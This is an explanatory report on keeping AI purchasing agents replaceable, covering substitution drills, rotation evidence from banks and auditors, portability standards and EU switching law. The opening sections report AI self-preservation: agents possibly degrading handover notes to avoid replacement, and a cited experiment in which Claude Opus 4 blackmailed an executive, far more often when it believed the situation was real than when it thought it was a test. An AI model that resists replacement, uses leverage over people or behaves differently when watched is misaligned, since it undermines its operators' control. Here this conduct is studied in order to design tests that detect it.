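The distributor can check for unnecessary notes by hiding the newest hundred pages from a copy of the agent and giving it old orders. If the copy buys just as well, those pages were unnecessary. But an instruction to keep detailed notes would also produce unnecessary pages, so they alone prove little. It would be more suspicious if the agent kept adding scripts that saved no money and that no other model could use.

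Comparing documentation across jobs is difficult because a firm is more likely to replace an agent whose work is already disorganized. Poor notes would then be correlated with a high risk of replacement even if the agent didn't know about the risk. To avoid this, the distributor could randomly choose which of its agents will face a review, tell only those agents, and compare the notes they write afterwards with those of the other agents.

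The distributor can also run an experiment on AI agents that nobody could run on a manager. It can start three groups of copies from the same notes and give them the same orders. One group receives no news. Another reads an email saying that a rival will take over next month. A third reads that a second agent will soon share the work, which is also a reason to write clear notes but does not threaten the agent's position. A different model then handles a set of old orders using each group's notes. If it does worst with the notes from the group that expected a rival, the agent has probably acted to keep its position. If it does best with those notes, the agent has prepared a good handover.

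Each group would need many copies, because a model's work varies from one run to the next. A positive result would also not establish whether the behaviour came from training that rewarded retention. Running the same test on earlier and later versions of the agent might help answer that, if the provider disclosed when it began to train on renewals.

The agent must also believe the email is real. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of runs where it said it was being tested. The distributor should therefore put its announcement among ordinary messages about late pallets and invoices, and not ask the agent what it thinks of being replaced.

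## Do rotation, mandatory absence and substitution drills keep agents replaceable?

Substitution drills can probably keep an AI agent replaceable at a much lower cost than regularly replacing it. But the evidence comes from bank staff and auditors, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on AI agents.

Employers already use three related practices with people. Enforced leave keeps employees away from work long enough for anything they are hiding to come to light. Rotation moves them to other roles before they build up private relationships or information that only they hold. Cross-training gives a colleague enough practice to take over. In a *substitution drill*, which borrows from all three, a successor does the incumbent's work in a planned test and the organization measures the replacement gap.

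### Two weeks away from the work

In its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), the Federal Reserve advised American banks to keep employees in sensitive jobs, such as trading and wire transfers, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. It issued the guidance after illegal trading had caused large losses, and reasoned that most internal frauds need the offender's constant presence. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, has a similar policy and explains that an embezzler has to be there to alter records and answer awkward questions (quoted in BankersOnline's *What Is Required for Vacations by the FDIC?*).

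When a bank sends an employee on mandatory holiday, it must also cut off his remote access, stop colleagues from carrying out his instructions, and have someone else process his daily work. The absence should last until all his pending transactions have cleared. Small banks may rotate assignments continuously instead.

The catering distributor's purchasing agent runs without breaks, so the distributor would have to create an absence by suspending every copy of the agent and any scripts that run on a timer. If suppliers invoice at the end of the month and the distributor pays thirty days later, some orders take two months to clear, so a two-week suspension may be too short.

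The agent's notes are a harder problem, because they are in effect instructions from an absent employee. If the agent wrote that paper goods need no second quote, a stand-in that follows the notes will repeat the habit instead of exposing it. The distributor therefore needs two tests. In the first, the stand-in looks for hidden problems by working from the ledger, the contracts and the suppliers' emails, without the notes. The second tests whether the distributor could manage without the agent, so the stand-in should have the notes.

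Frauds tend to be smaller where employers enforce leave or rotate staff. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Employers with job rotation or mandatory vacation lost a median of $65,000 to frauds that typically lasted 8 months. Employers with neither lost a median of $128,000 to frauds that typically lasted 12 months.

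This is only a correlation. Larger victims were more likely to have such a policy (32 percent, compared with 8 percent of those with fewer than 100 employees), but size probably explains little of the difference in losses, because median losses were fairly similar in small and large organizations. Employers that enforce leave probably take other precautions too. Losses were also 36 percent lower at employers with support programmes for staff, which are not designed to detect fraud, so much of the 49 percent reduction may come from employers being more careful in general. The shorter duration is harder to explain this way, because frauds lasted just as long with support programmes as without them.

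### Loan officers who expected a successor

The strongest evidence on rotation comes from a multinational bank in Argentina, which recommended that loan officers stop handling a borrower after three years. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) uses the bank's records on 100 officers and 1,248 firms. Each month, the officer rated each firm's risk from 1 (lowest) to 5. She had usually recommended the lending too, so a bad rating reflected badly on her own judgement.

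At the end of an officer's second year with a firm, when she was still unlikely to be moved, her ratings did little to predict default. Firms she rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms she rated 1, after the researchers allowed for other banks' ratings of the same firms. At the end of the third year, the difference was 28 percentage points. The ratings predicted default better even where the officer stayed, so the prospect of a successor was enough to improve them. Computer-calculated ratings based on the firms' accounts and repayments showed no such pattern, which suggests that the officers had changed rather than the firms.

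Officers had a career reason to report bad news themselves. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed about 15 percent fewer firms, but the damage to her career was two to four times as large if her successor exposed the bad news. The oldest quarter of officers, who presumably had less need to prove themselves, did not change their ratings.

For AI agents, rotation is more useful for finding problems than for deterring them. The purchasing agent has no career to protect, so telling it about a coming rotation may not make its weekly summaries more honest. In the blackmail experiments, similar news made some models behave worse. A new agent, like a new loan officer, has no reason to hide its predecessor's mistakes, so it can report the ones it recognizes. But if it runs the same model as its predecessor, it may make the same mistakes and see nothing wrong.

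Rotation can also make the work worse. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, examined 43,771 one-year crop loans at an Indian bank that moved its officers after about three years. Loans that an officer made in the last six months of her expected posting were 10 percent more likely to default than her earlier ones. The figure was 18 percent for the last three months and 22 percent for the last month.

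Bhowal and colleagues think the officers shirked because nobody could blame them. The farmers had no accounts or tax returns, and each loan fell due after the officer was supposed to have left, so the bank could not tell whether she had chosen a bad borrower or her successor had failed to follow up. Loans did worse even when the officer unexpectedly stayed, so the farmers' loss of a familiar contact cannot fully explain this.

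The Argentine officers left documents that a successor could check, while the Indian officers left very little. The distributor is closer to the Argentine bank because its purchasing agent keeps a log, although the log may not include the agent's reasons. If the distributor runs short of glasses two months after a changeover, it will want to know why the old agent chose that supplier, so the old agent has to record its reasons when it places the order.

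### What auditors' clients pay for a fresh look

Many countries make listed companies change the partner who leads their audit, or the whole audit firm, after a set number of years. Regulators hope a newcomer will notice what a long-serving auditor has stopped questioning.

Changing only the audit partner seems to achieve little in the United States. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, covers American public companies from 2008 to 2014, including 2,385 mandatory partner changes according to CPA Practice Advisor. On average, audit quality did not decline as a partner's tenure lengthened, and there was little evidence that new partners brought a fresh perspective. Audit hours rose after a rotation, while fees fell. An earlier version, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), found that early, unscheduled partner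 changes and changes of audit firm were both more disruptive than scheduled partner changes.

The drawbacks were clearer in Italy, where companies had to change their whole audit firm. Cameran and colleagues found in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* that new auditors worked 17 percent more hours than normal in the first year and charged 16 percent less. They later raised their fees by more than the discount. The quality of clients' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after the change than later.

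Other studies are more favourable to rotation. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, examined the main risks that European auditors describe in their reports and concluded that a new firm brings a fresh look. He suggests that new partners have less influence because audit firms introduce them gradually. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality Under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* found that a new partner improved audit quality in Italy, but it studied this only where the law also required a change of firm. According to *Study on the Audit Directive*, companies' audit committees thought the EU's rotation rules had improved audits, although the rules did little for competition.

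Moving the purchasing agent to its provider's next model is like changing the audit partner, and moving it to another provider is like changing the audit firm. If the Federsel result carries over, changing providers is more likely to reveal a bad habit, but it costs more. For the larger version of the distributor, even an easy move to another provider costs $200,000, so rotating every two years would cost $100,000 a year. A new provider might offer a discount but could recover the money later, as the Italian auditors did. The distributor can get much of the same information by testing another provider's agent without moving to it.

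### Paying for a spare

Firms can also protect themselves by having two people learn the same thing. In *Employee opportunism and redundancy in firms*, Feinstein and Stein (1988) consider a researcher who learns enough from a project to leave and develop the product himself. The researcher has less to gain by leaving if somebody else at the firm may be working on the same project, because he could face a competitor. Similarly, a client is less likely to follow a departing partner if other partners also know the client. The model leaves out any production benefit from the duplicate work, so the firm pays for it only as protection.

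They also considered a bonus for people who leave, but in their model it is never worth the cost, because the firm would have to pay everyone who left, including those leaving to exploit what they had learned.

The purchasing agent will not set up a rival business, but its provider can raise the fee. A second agent that already does some of the purchasing would weaken the provider's bargaining position. Running one full time at $8,000 a month would cost $96,000 a year, but giving it a tenth of the orders would cost $9,600 if the fee is proportional to the work. The distributor should choose that tenth at random, or the second agent may learn to buy only a few products, such as paper cups. The second agent should also use another provider's model, because a single provider could raise the price of both.

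The distributor can also keep a human substitute's skills current by having one of the former buyers do the purchasing by hand for two days every quarter. At a salary of $50,000, those eight days a year would cost about $1,600, and the distributor would still have someone who could tell a good order from a bad one.

### A drill for the purchasing agent

The distributor could run a drill as follows.

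1. It copies the notes, scripts, instructions and test cases as they stood on 31 March, without warning the agent.
2. It freezes the incumbent's access to the copy and to the successor. The incumbent keeps placing real orders, but it cannot edit the copied notes or answer questions.
3. It starts a successor on another provider's model, with nothing but the copied records and a practice version of the company's systems.
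4. It gives the successor 400 purchasing decisions from April to June, each with the emails and stock levels from that day.
5. A former buyer judges both agents' orders without knowing which agent placed which.
6. An engineer and the buyer trace each of the successor's bad orders to a cause, then add whatever was missing to the live records.
7. The distributor repeats the drill six months later with different orders.

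The date of the copy matters because later notes would reveal what happened next. If a supplier went bankrupt in May, a successor that could read about it would avoid that supplier in April's orders. The buyer is necessary because an order that differs from the original isn't always worse, and nobody knows whether a supplier the distributor didn't use would have delivered on time.

Suppose the incumbent placed 32 bad orders out of 400 and the successor placed 88.

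| Why the successor's order was bad | Number | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The notes lacked a fact | 30 | Write it down |
| The notes had the fact, but the successor missed or misread it | 22 | Rewrite the note or improve the search |
| A script or connection failed | 16 | Repair it and record what it is for |
| The successor had everything it needed and chose badly | 20 | Try a better model |

Better records and repairs could address the first 68. If they prevented three-quarters of those, the successor would place 37 bad orders, close to the incumbent's 32. To express the replacement gap in dollars, the distributor would have to estimate the cost of each mistake, because one missed delivery before a holiday can cost more than fifty overpriced boxes of napkins.

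A drill is a weaker test of replaceability if the successor can consult the incumbent. Suppose the successor places 50 bad orders instead of 88 after questioning the old agent. That is a fair forecast of a friendly handover, but the successor will have nobody to ask if the provider fails or cuts off access. The Federal Reserve forbids instructions from absent employees for a similar reason. The difference of 38 orders is still useful because it shows how much the incumbent adds to the records. The distributor should therefore run the drill without the incumbent first, then allow questions and write down the answers that help.

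Once the successor does well on old orders, the distributor could suspend the incumbent's access to one category of goods for two weeks and let the successor place the real orders. This would show whether suppliers will accept instructions from an unfamiliar sender and whether the new login works, which old orders cannot show. The distributor could start with paper cups in a quiet month and later try glassware before a holiday.

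### Who runs such tests

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit plans for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. Firms must document these plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. They must also identify alternatives and be able to leave a service without disrupting their business. A bank that bought an AI agent to process payments would probably need such a plan. But the law gives each firm some room to decide how thorough a test its size and risks call for, so a bank could perhaps satisfy its supervisor with much less than a full substitution drill.

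The sales-software company 6sense evaluates every new agent in seven areas, according to IT Brew, using pass-or-fail tests and complete records of the steps the agent took. This covers part of a substitution drill, because the tests check whether a new model does the work, but they don't check whether a different agent could take over from the records alone. Published accounts of companies testing AI agents for such a takeover are hard to find.

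Mike Gualtieri of Forrester advises companies to keep agents' instructions simple and precise, even if that means splitting one agent into several, because he expects different models to then behave more alike. Splitting the purchasing agent would also make drills take less work, since the distributor could test the part that compares quotes without rebuilding the part that matches invoices.

### How much a drill programme is worth

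The value of drills depends on how likely a forced exit is and how much cheaper the drills would make it. If *p* is the chance of a forced exit in a given year, then

yearly value = *p* × (cost of exit without drills − cost of exit with drills)

The switching cost calculated earlier for the larger distributor was $487,000 if the successor's shortfall took six months to halve, and $200,000 if it took one month. If drills cut that time from six months to one, they would save $287,000 in a forced exit. If the chance of a forced exit is 15 percent a year, the drills are worth 0.15 × $287,000, or about $43,000 a year.

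| Yearly chance of forced exit | Worth of drills that save $287,000 | Worth of drills that save half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14,350 | $7,175 |
| 15% | $43,050 | $21,525 |
| 30% | $86,100 | $43,050 |

A drill might take two weeks of an engineer's time at $4,000 a week, a week of the former buyer's time at $1,000, and $1,000 in model fees. Two drills a year would then cost $20,000. If they achieved the full saving, they would pay for themselves when the chance of a forced exit was at least 7 percent. If they achieved half of it, the chance would have to be at least 14 percent.

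The full saving is optimistic, because it requires the successor to learn six times as fast. Drills may still help, because in the experiments on agent memory, most errors with inherited notes came from facts the writer had left out, and a drill can reveal those omissions. But no study has measured how much drills speed up a real takeover. The 15 percent is also an assumption. Providers retire model versions more often than that, but a retirement usually leaves the notes and the harness in place, so less is lost than in a full exit.

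Small firms should spend much less. Only $45,000 of the distributor's original $80,000 switching cost was output lost while the successor learned. Even if drills eliminated all of that loss, they would be worth $6,750 a year at the same 15 percent, less than one full drill costs. A test with 50 old orders and an afternoon of the former buyer's time would make more sense.

These figures leave out bargaining. If the larger distributor can exit more cheaply, its agent's provider has less room to raise the fee. Drills that prevented an increase of even $1,000 a month would save the distributor another $12,000 a year without an exit. The distributor would also have less reason to put up with skipped quotes.

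The provider has to believe that the distributor can leave, so the distributor has a reason to tell it about a successful drill. A bad result would make the provider doubt this, so the distributor should not store drill results on the provider's platform.

### What drills miss

A drill tests ordinary work better than emergencies. If a product recall happens once in five years, a two-week drill has less than a 1 percent chance of coinciding with one. Old orders cover a longer period, but the agent has worked for only eighteen months and may never have handled a recall. The distributor can invent a recall for the test, but only if somebody remembers what one involves, including who to call when the supplier's office is closed.

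Some knowledge becomes useful only when other things fail. A warehouse manager may know that one supplier will open on a Sunday for an old customer, but never mention it because the purchasing agent has never needed a Sunday delivery. An ordinary drill would not reveal this fact, because no order would go wrong without it. Asking staff and former buyers about the worst weeks they remember might uncover it.

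The people involved also behave differently in a test. Staff who know a drill is under way may quietly correct the successor's mistakes. Suppliers receive no orders in a practice run, so it won't show whether a sales rep would take advantage of a newcomer. If the distributor reuses the same 400 orders, its notes may end up covering those orders well and few others.

A successful drill also shows only that the successor tested can take over. By the time the distributor needs to switch, that model may have been retired, or its provider may have raised its price. Testing two possible successors would help, though it would nearly double the cost.

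Drills that replace one agent at a time can hide a shortage of employees who can help the replacements. The former buyer may be able to guide one new agent through its first month, but if the provider fails, several new agents could need help from the same few employees at once.

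## How far do portability standards and switching rules reduce lock-in?

Shared standards make it easier to reconnect an agent's tools after switching providers, and EU law gives many business customers a right to take their data with them. Both help with *portability*, which is how much of an agent's memory, tools and settings still works after the model or provider changes. But neither makes the new agent behave like the old one, and the most widely adopted standards don't cover memory.

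### Four standards and a gap

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way of connecting agents to tools and data. It lets provider A's and provider B's agents use the same connector to the distributor's ledger, when the distributor might otherwise need a separate connector for each. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025. The existing maintainers still run it, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation*.

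The MCP version of 28 July 2026 is the largest revision so far. The maintainers now promise at least twelve months between declaring a feature obsolete and removing it (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*), which is longer than the notice most providers give before they retire a model. A company can also use its central login system to control who can use which MCP connections. The distributor's IT staff could therefore approve a successor's access to the ledger and the warehouse system in one place, but not its access to suppliers' portals.

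The new version is *stateless*, meaning that the tool's software can handle each request without a record of earlier ones. This makes connections cheaper to run, but any record of a half-finished negotiation must be stored elsewhere, usually in the harness or on the provider's computers. New features are now optional extensions, so a tool that relies on one will not fully work in a harness that lacks it.

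Agent2Agent (A2A) covers messages between agents. Each agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, which other agents read before sending it work. Google launched the standard in April 2025, and the first stable version appeared in March 2026. A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation that August with the support of more than 150 organizations, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). That figure is a count of supporters, not of agents in use, though the foundation also lists companies running A2A in production, including Huawei. If a supplier's sales agent used A2A, it could deal with the distributor's new agent without a custom integration. The standard would not affect what the sales agent had learned about the old agent, which might include that it always accepted a second quote.

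Two simpler formats store instructions for agents. AGENTS.md is a text file that describes a project's conventions to any agent that reads it. Agent Skills, which Anthropic opened to other companies in December 2025, puts a written procedure and any scripts it needs in a folder. Both are easy to copy, but a procedure written for one model can be much less useful with another, as the experiments on inherited skills showed.

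The foundation describes its projects as layers covering instructions, the software that runs an agent, tools, traffic control and communication between agents, with no layer for memory. The company Letta publishes a format called Agent File, which packs an agent's instructions, memory, tools and model settings into one file, but its portability depends on how many other harnesses can open it.

The gap may reflect the companies' interests. The foundation began with contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. Rivals can agree on a shared way to connect agents to tools because every provider's agent becomes more useful when it can reach more of them, whereas a common memory format would mostly help customers leave. Self-interest may not be the main reason, though, because a memory format would also be harder to design. Developers still disagree about whether memory should consist of notes,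 records or full histories.

### One move between two providers

Suppose the distributor moves its purchasing agent from provider A to provider B, and both support all four standards.

| Item | Arrives intact | Needs rework | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections to the ledger and warehouse | The MCP connectors | New logins, and any extension B does not support | Nothing |
| Messages with suppliers' agents | The A2A message format | A new card, which suppliers must accept | What each side had learned about the other |
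| Instructions and procedures | The text | Wording tuned to the old model | Nothing |
| The forty scripts | The code | Scripts that call functions in A's harness | Reasons that nobody recorded |
| Several hundred pages of notes | The text, if A exports it | Search index and unclear entries | Facts that A's agent never wrote down |
| Orders in progress | Emails and ledger entries | A written summary of each order | The old model's hidden reasoning |
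| An adapter, if there is one | Nothing | A new one, trained from old records | The old adapter's use |
| The $5,000 spending limit | Nothing | A new record of good orders | The finance director's trust in the old agent |

The savings are mostly in the first two rows. Suppose $12,000 of the $35,000 the distributor would spend on labour is for connections, and MCP removes three-quarters of that $12,000. The switching cost then drops from $80,000 to $71,000. The saving is worthwhile, but MCP doesn't reduce the $45,000 of work lost while the successor learns.

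Whether A exports the notes matters far more. Suppose the $45,000 applies only if the successor has them, and that without them it would start $20,000 a month behind the incumbent and catch up steadily over a year. The lost output would then be $120,000. A distributor should probably prefer a provider with better memory export to one with better MCP support.

Memory import tools transfer less than their name suggests. Anthropic's tool for Claude, for example, gives the user a prompt to paste into the old assistant. The old assistant then writes a summary of its memory, which the user pastes into Claude. A summary works well enough for someone's job title and preferred tone, but the old model selects what to include and may leave out important facts, as the models in the memory experiments did. For several hundred pages of supplier notes, the distributor would want the files themselves.

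### Records the customer cannot read

Some of an agent's working state never reaches the customer in a usable form. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, an article from the software company Mozilla.ai, describes three kinds of such state at OpenAI.

The first is stored conversation history, which a customer's harness can leave with OpenAI and refer back to instead of resending it each time. The second is the hidden reasoning a model does before it answers. A customer that stores the history itself receives this reasoning only in encrypted form, and can send it back to OpenAI but not read it. The third is the compressed session. When a conversation grows too long, OpenAI's software can shrink it into an encrypted item that keeps the important parts. The customer cannot read this item or translate it for another provider's model. Anthropic and Google also encrypt their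 models' reasoning.

These features improve agents' performance. On ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts models in unfamiliar interactive environments, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent by keeping its reasoning between turns and compressing its history, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. A customer that avoids hidden state to stay portable may therefore get a worse agent, at least on long tasks.

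A customer who leaves OpenAI would not necessarily lose 25 points, because the next provider may have similar features and the new agent can build up its own hidden state as soon as it starts. The customer would lose the state of any work under way. The article sensibly recommends treating provider-held state as temporary and keeping the permanent record elsewhere, although Mozilla.ai is building a product for doing so and gains if developers worry.

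How much the distributor could lose by switching depends on how it runs the agent. If the agent opens a new session for each order and saves what it learns to the notes, the distributor would lose the reasoning behind perhaps a dozen open orders. If the agent has worked for eighteen months in one continuous, repeatedly compressed session, most of its experience might exist only in an encrypted item. The two agents could place identical orders, so nobody would notice the difference in normal use. A substitution drill would reveal it before the distributor tried to leave, because the successor could not read the encrypted item.

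### The EU's switching rules

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, sets switching rules for "data processing services", meaning cloud services that give customers on-demand access to shared and adjustable computing resources. EU lawmakers made the rules binding because few providers had taken up the earlier voluntary codes.

A customer must be able to start a switch with no more than two months' notice. The provider then has 30 days to help complete it while keeping the service running. If 30 days is technically impossible, the provider must justify a longer period, up to seven months. After the transition, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. A distributor in the EU that gave notice on 1 February could therefore finish switching by 1 May and retrieve any remaining data until the end of May.

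Whether three months is enough depends on how fast the successor learns. At the larger distributor, the successor's work was at first worth 40 percent less than the incumbent's. If it practised on draft orders from the day of the notice and the shortfall halved every month, it would be 5 percent behind by 1 May. If the shortfall took six months to halve, it would still be 28 percent behind. The customer may extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks appropriate, while paying the normal fees. For AI agents, this could be one of the most useful clauses in the law, because it gives a successor that learns slowly the long period it needs to run alongside the incumbent.

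From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for the switch itself, including for transferring data out. Until then, they may charge only what the switch costs them. This change, which has had the most publicity, will probably matter least to the distributor because its notes contain so little data. TechRound reports that Amazon's cloud business already gives customers 100 gigabytes of free transfers each month, and that most of them pay nothing.

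*EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists the charges that remain: ordinary service fees, data charges for using two providers in parallel and the customer's own migration costs. Providers may also charge a proportionate penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. If the distributor paid $8,000 a month, had ten months left and owed half the remaining fees, the penalty would be $40,000, or half of its original switching cost. According to *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* (Greenberg Traurig), it is still unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only demand a transfer of its data.

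### Does the law cover an agent's memory?

If the EU Data Act applies to a purchasing agent, its switching rules probably cover much of the data the agent holds. Gauci (2026), in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, argues that a model sold to businesses by the amount of text processed is hard to distinguish from any other cloud service. Consumer chatbots probably fall outside the law. The European Commission's guidance excludes a music-streaming service because its customers pay for music rather than computing, and chatbot users similarly pay for answers. Business products in which the customer manages workspaces, roles and data retention are closer to the cloud services the law was written for, and a purchasing agent with logins and a memory store looks more like these. But NORDIA Law's *What Does Cloud Switching Under The Data Act Require Of Providers* (2026) describes the boundary as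 unsettled for some AI services.

A customer has weaker protection if the provider built the agent mainly for that customer and does not sell it widely, because the ban on switching charges then does not apply.

Customers of covered services may export the input and output data that their use generates directly or indirectly, along with *metadata*, which describes that data. The law excludes anything protected by a provider's or third party's intellectual property rights or trade secrets. It doesn't mention agents' notes or adapters, so the classification below is an interpretation.

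| What the provider holds | Can the customer demand it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, price lists and orders the distributor supplied | Yes | They are input data |
| Notes the agent wrote | Probably | They are output from the distributor's use |
| Logs of the agent's actions | Probably | They are output or metadata |
| Compressed sessions and hidden reasoning | Doubtful | The distributor's use generated them, but the provider can claim a trade secret |
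| An adapter trained on the distributor's orders | Doubtful | It combines the distributor's data with the provider's methods |
| The general model | No | It belongs to the provider |

Gauci reads the Act more narrowly, as giving customers no way to obtain model outputs as such. He relies on a passage excluding information that complex proprietary algorithms infer or derive. But that passage concerns data from connected products such as cars, and the definition that governs switching expressly includes output data, so the text seems to favour the customer on this point.

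A provider that withholds data as trade secrets must specify the categories in the contract, and withholding them must not impede or delay the switch. A distributor can therefore check the list before signing and, if "memory" is on it, should negotiate or look elsewhere.

Even after a full export, the customer still has to get the new service to work like the old one, which is the hardest part of switching. The Act defines *functional equivalence* as a new service delivering a "materially comparable outcome in response to the same input" for features that both services offer. A firm replacing its AI purchasing agent would want this, but the Act requires providers to help achieve it only for basic infrastructure, such as servers and networks. Providers of other services must offer open interfaces and, where no official standard exists, export the data in a common machine-readable format. Lawmakers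 could hardly have required more, since no provider can ensure that a rival's model makes the same decisions as its own.

### Changes under negotiation, and other countries

The Commission proposed amendments to the switching rules in November 2025. The compromise text that EU governments were discussing in the summer of 2026 would exempt two groups of contracts signed by 12 September 2025 from most of these rules until the contracts expire. The first group is contracts for services adapted mainly to a single customer, and the second is contracts with smaller providers. Neither exemption would cover infrastructure services, and the ban on switching charges would still apply. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) reports that draft opinions in two European Parliament committees would delete these exemptions, partly because providers might relabel standard products as custom-made.

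The governments agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament is expected to settle its own in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), so none of the amendments is law yet. Even if they pass, the exemptions would not affect a distributor that contracted for its agent after September 2025.

On 29 October the Commission adopted model clauses for cloud contracts, including a set on switching and exit. The clauses are voluntary, but Cybersecurity360's *Data Act* notes that courts may refer to them when judging whether a contract is unfair. The Dutch regulator's draft guidance includes a 28-question contract checklist for cloud providers (Rijo, 2026, *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*). A small firm without a lawyer could use either the clauses or the checklist to review an agent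 contract.

Britain and the United States have done less to help customers leave an AI provider. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that cloud competition was not working well, and reported that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider each year. British regulators have also written to ministers about personal AI agents, but the summary in the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* is mainly about legal compliance, risk and safeguards. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI agent standards initiative that supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, so the initiative could make agents more compatible without obliging any provider to export a customer's notes.

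### Lessons from phone numbers

The Data Act's preamble calls easy switching "a key condition for a more competitive market". The benefit is less certain in economic theory, because lock-in can also bring low opening prices. Telephone numbers provide a fairly clean test, since regulators made them portable on fixed dates.

Before toll-free numbers became portable in May 1993, an American company that changed its toll-free provider had to give up its number, which it might have spent years advertising. Viard (2007), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?*, compared AT&T's prices for business contracts with and without toll-free service. Prices on the toll-free contracts fell relative to the others as portability approached. AT&T had to offer old and new customers the same terms, so existing customers could get the lower prices too.

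Mobile numbers then became portable in 2003. *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (Park, 2011) found that average prices fell by about 7 percent on plans with many minutes and 5 percent on medium plans, but by only 1 percent on the smallest plans. Small customers such as the catering distributor may therefore gain little from portability.

These studies are good evidence that removing a switching cost can lower prices, but weaker evidence about AI agents. A phone number works the same way on every network, so letting customers keep theirs removed the largest obstacle to switching for many of them. An agent's connections are a small part of what the distributor would have to replace, so making them portable should have a smaller effect.

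The cloud market supports this caution. If most of Amazon's cloud customers already pay nothing for transfers, transfer fees cannot be what keeps most of them from leaving, and abolishing the fees would do little for a typical customer. It could still matter to the market, because the few customers that do pay may be large companies that account for much of the spending.

### Same interface, different behaviour

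A shared interface such as MCP guarantees that two agents can send the same request, but it doesn't guarantee that they use its fields the same way. Suppose the warehouse system has an ordering tool with fields for product, supplier and quantity, and one supplier quotes glasses by the case of 24. To order 12 cases, the old agent entered 12. The new agent counts individual glasses, so it enters 288. Both orders are valid and MCP delivers both correctly, but the second is for 288 cases.

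The distributor could prevent this by making the tool require a unit. More generally, it can move knowledge out of the agent and into the tools that every successor will use. A rule that orders over $5,000 need a person's approval is safer in the ordering tool than in a prompt, which the new agent could misread. But some knowledge cannot be built into a tool, such as when to stop pressing a supplier for a lower price.

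Standards can also shift lock-in to the features they don't cover. If every agent can reach the same tools, a provider can no longer keep customers by having the best connectors, so it has more reason to compete on memory, hidden reasoning and a harness tuned to its own model. Customers benefit because these features make agents better, but they are also the hardest features to move to a rival. Easy migration encourages firms to build more agents, and easy connections likewise encourage them to link each agent to more systems, which it will then learn about.

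Nobody seems to have tested this prediction. Researchers could follow companies that adopted MCP to see whether their migrations became cheaper overall, or whether the work moved from connections to memory and testing. Regulators may learn something similar from an EU investigation into cloud computing, which covers interoperability and contract terms and is due to report by May 2027.
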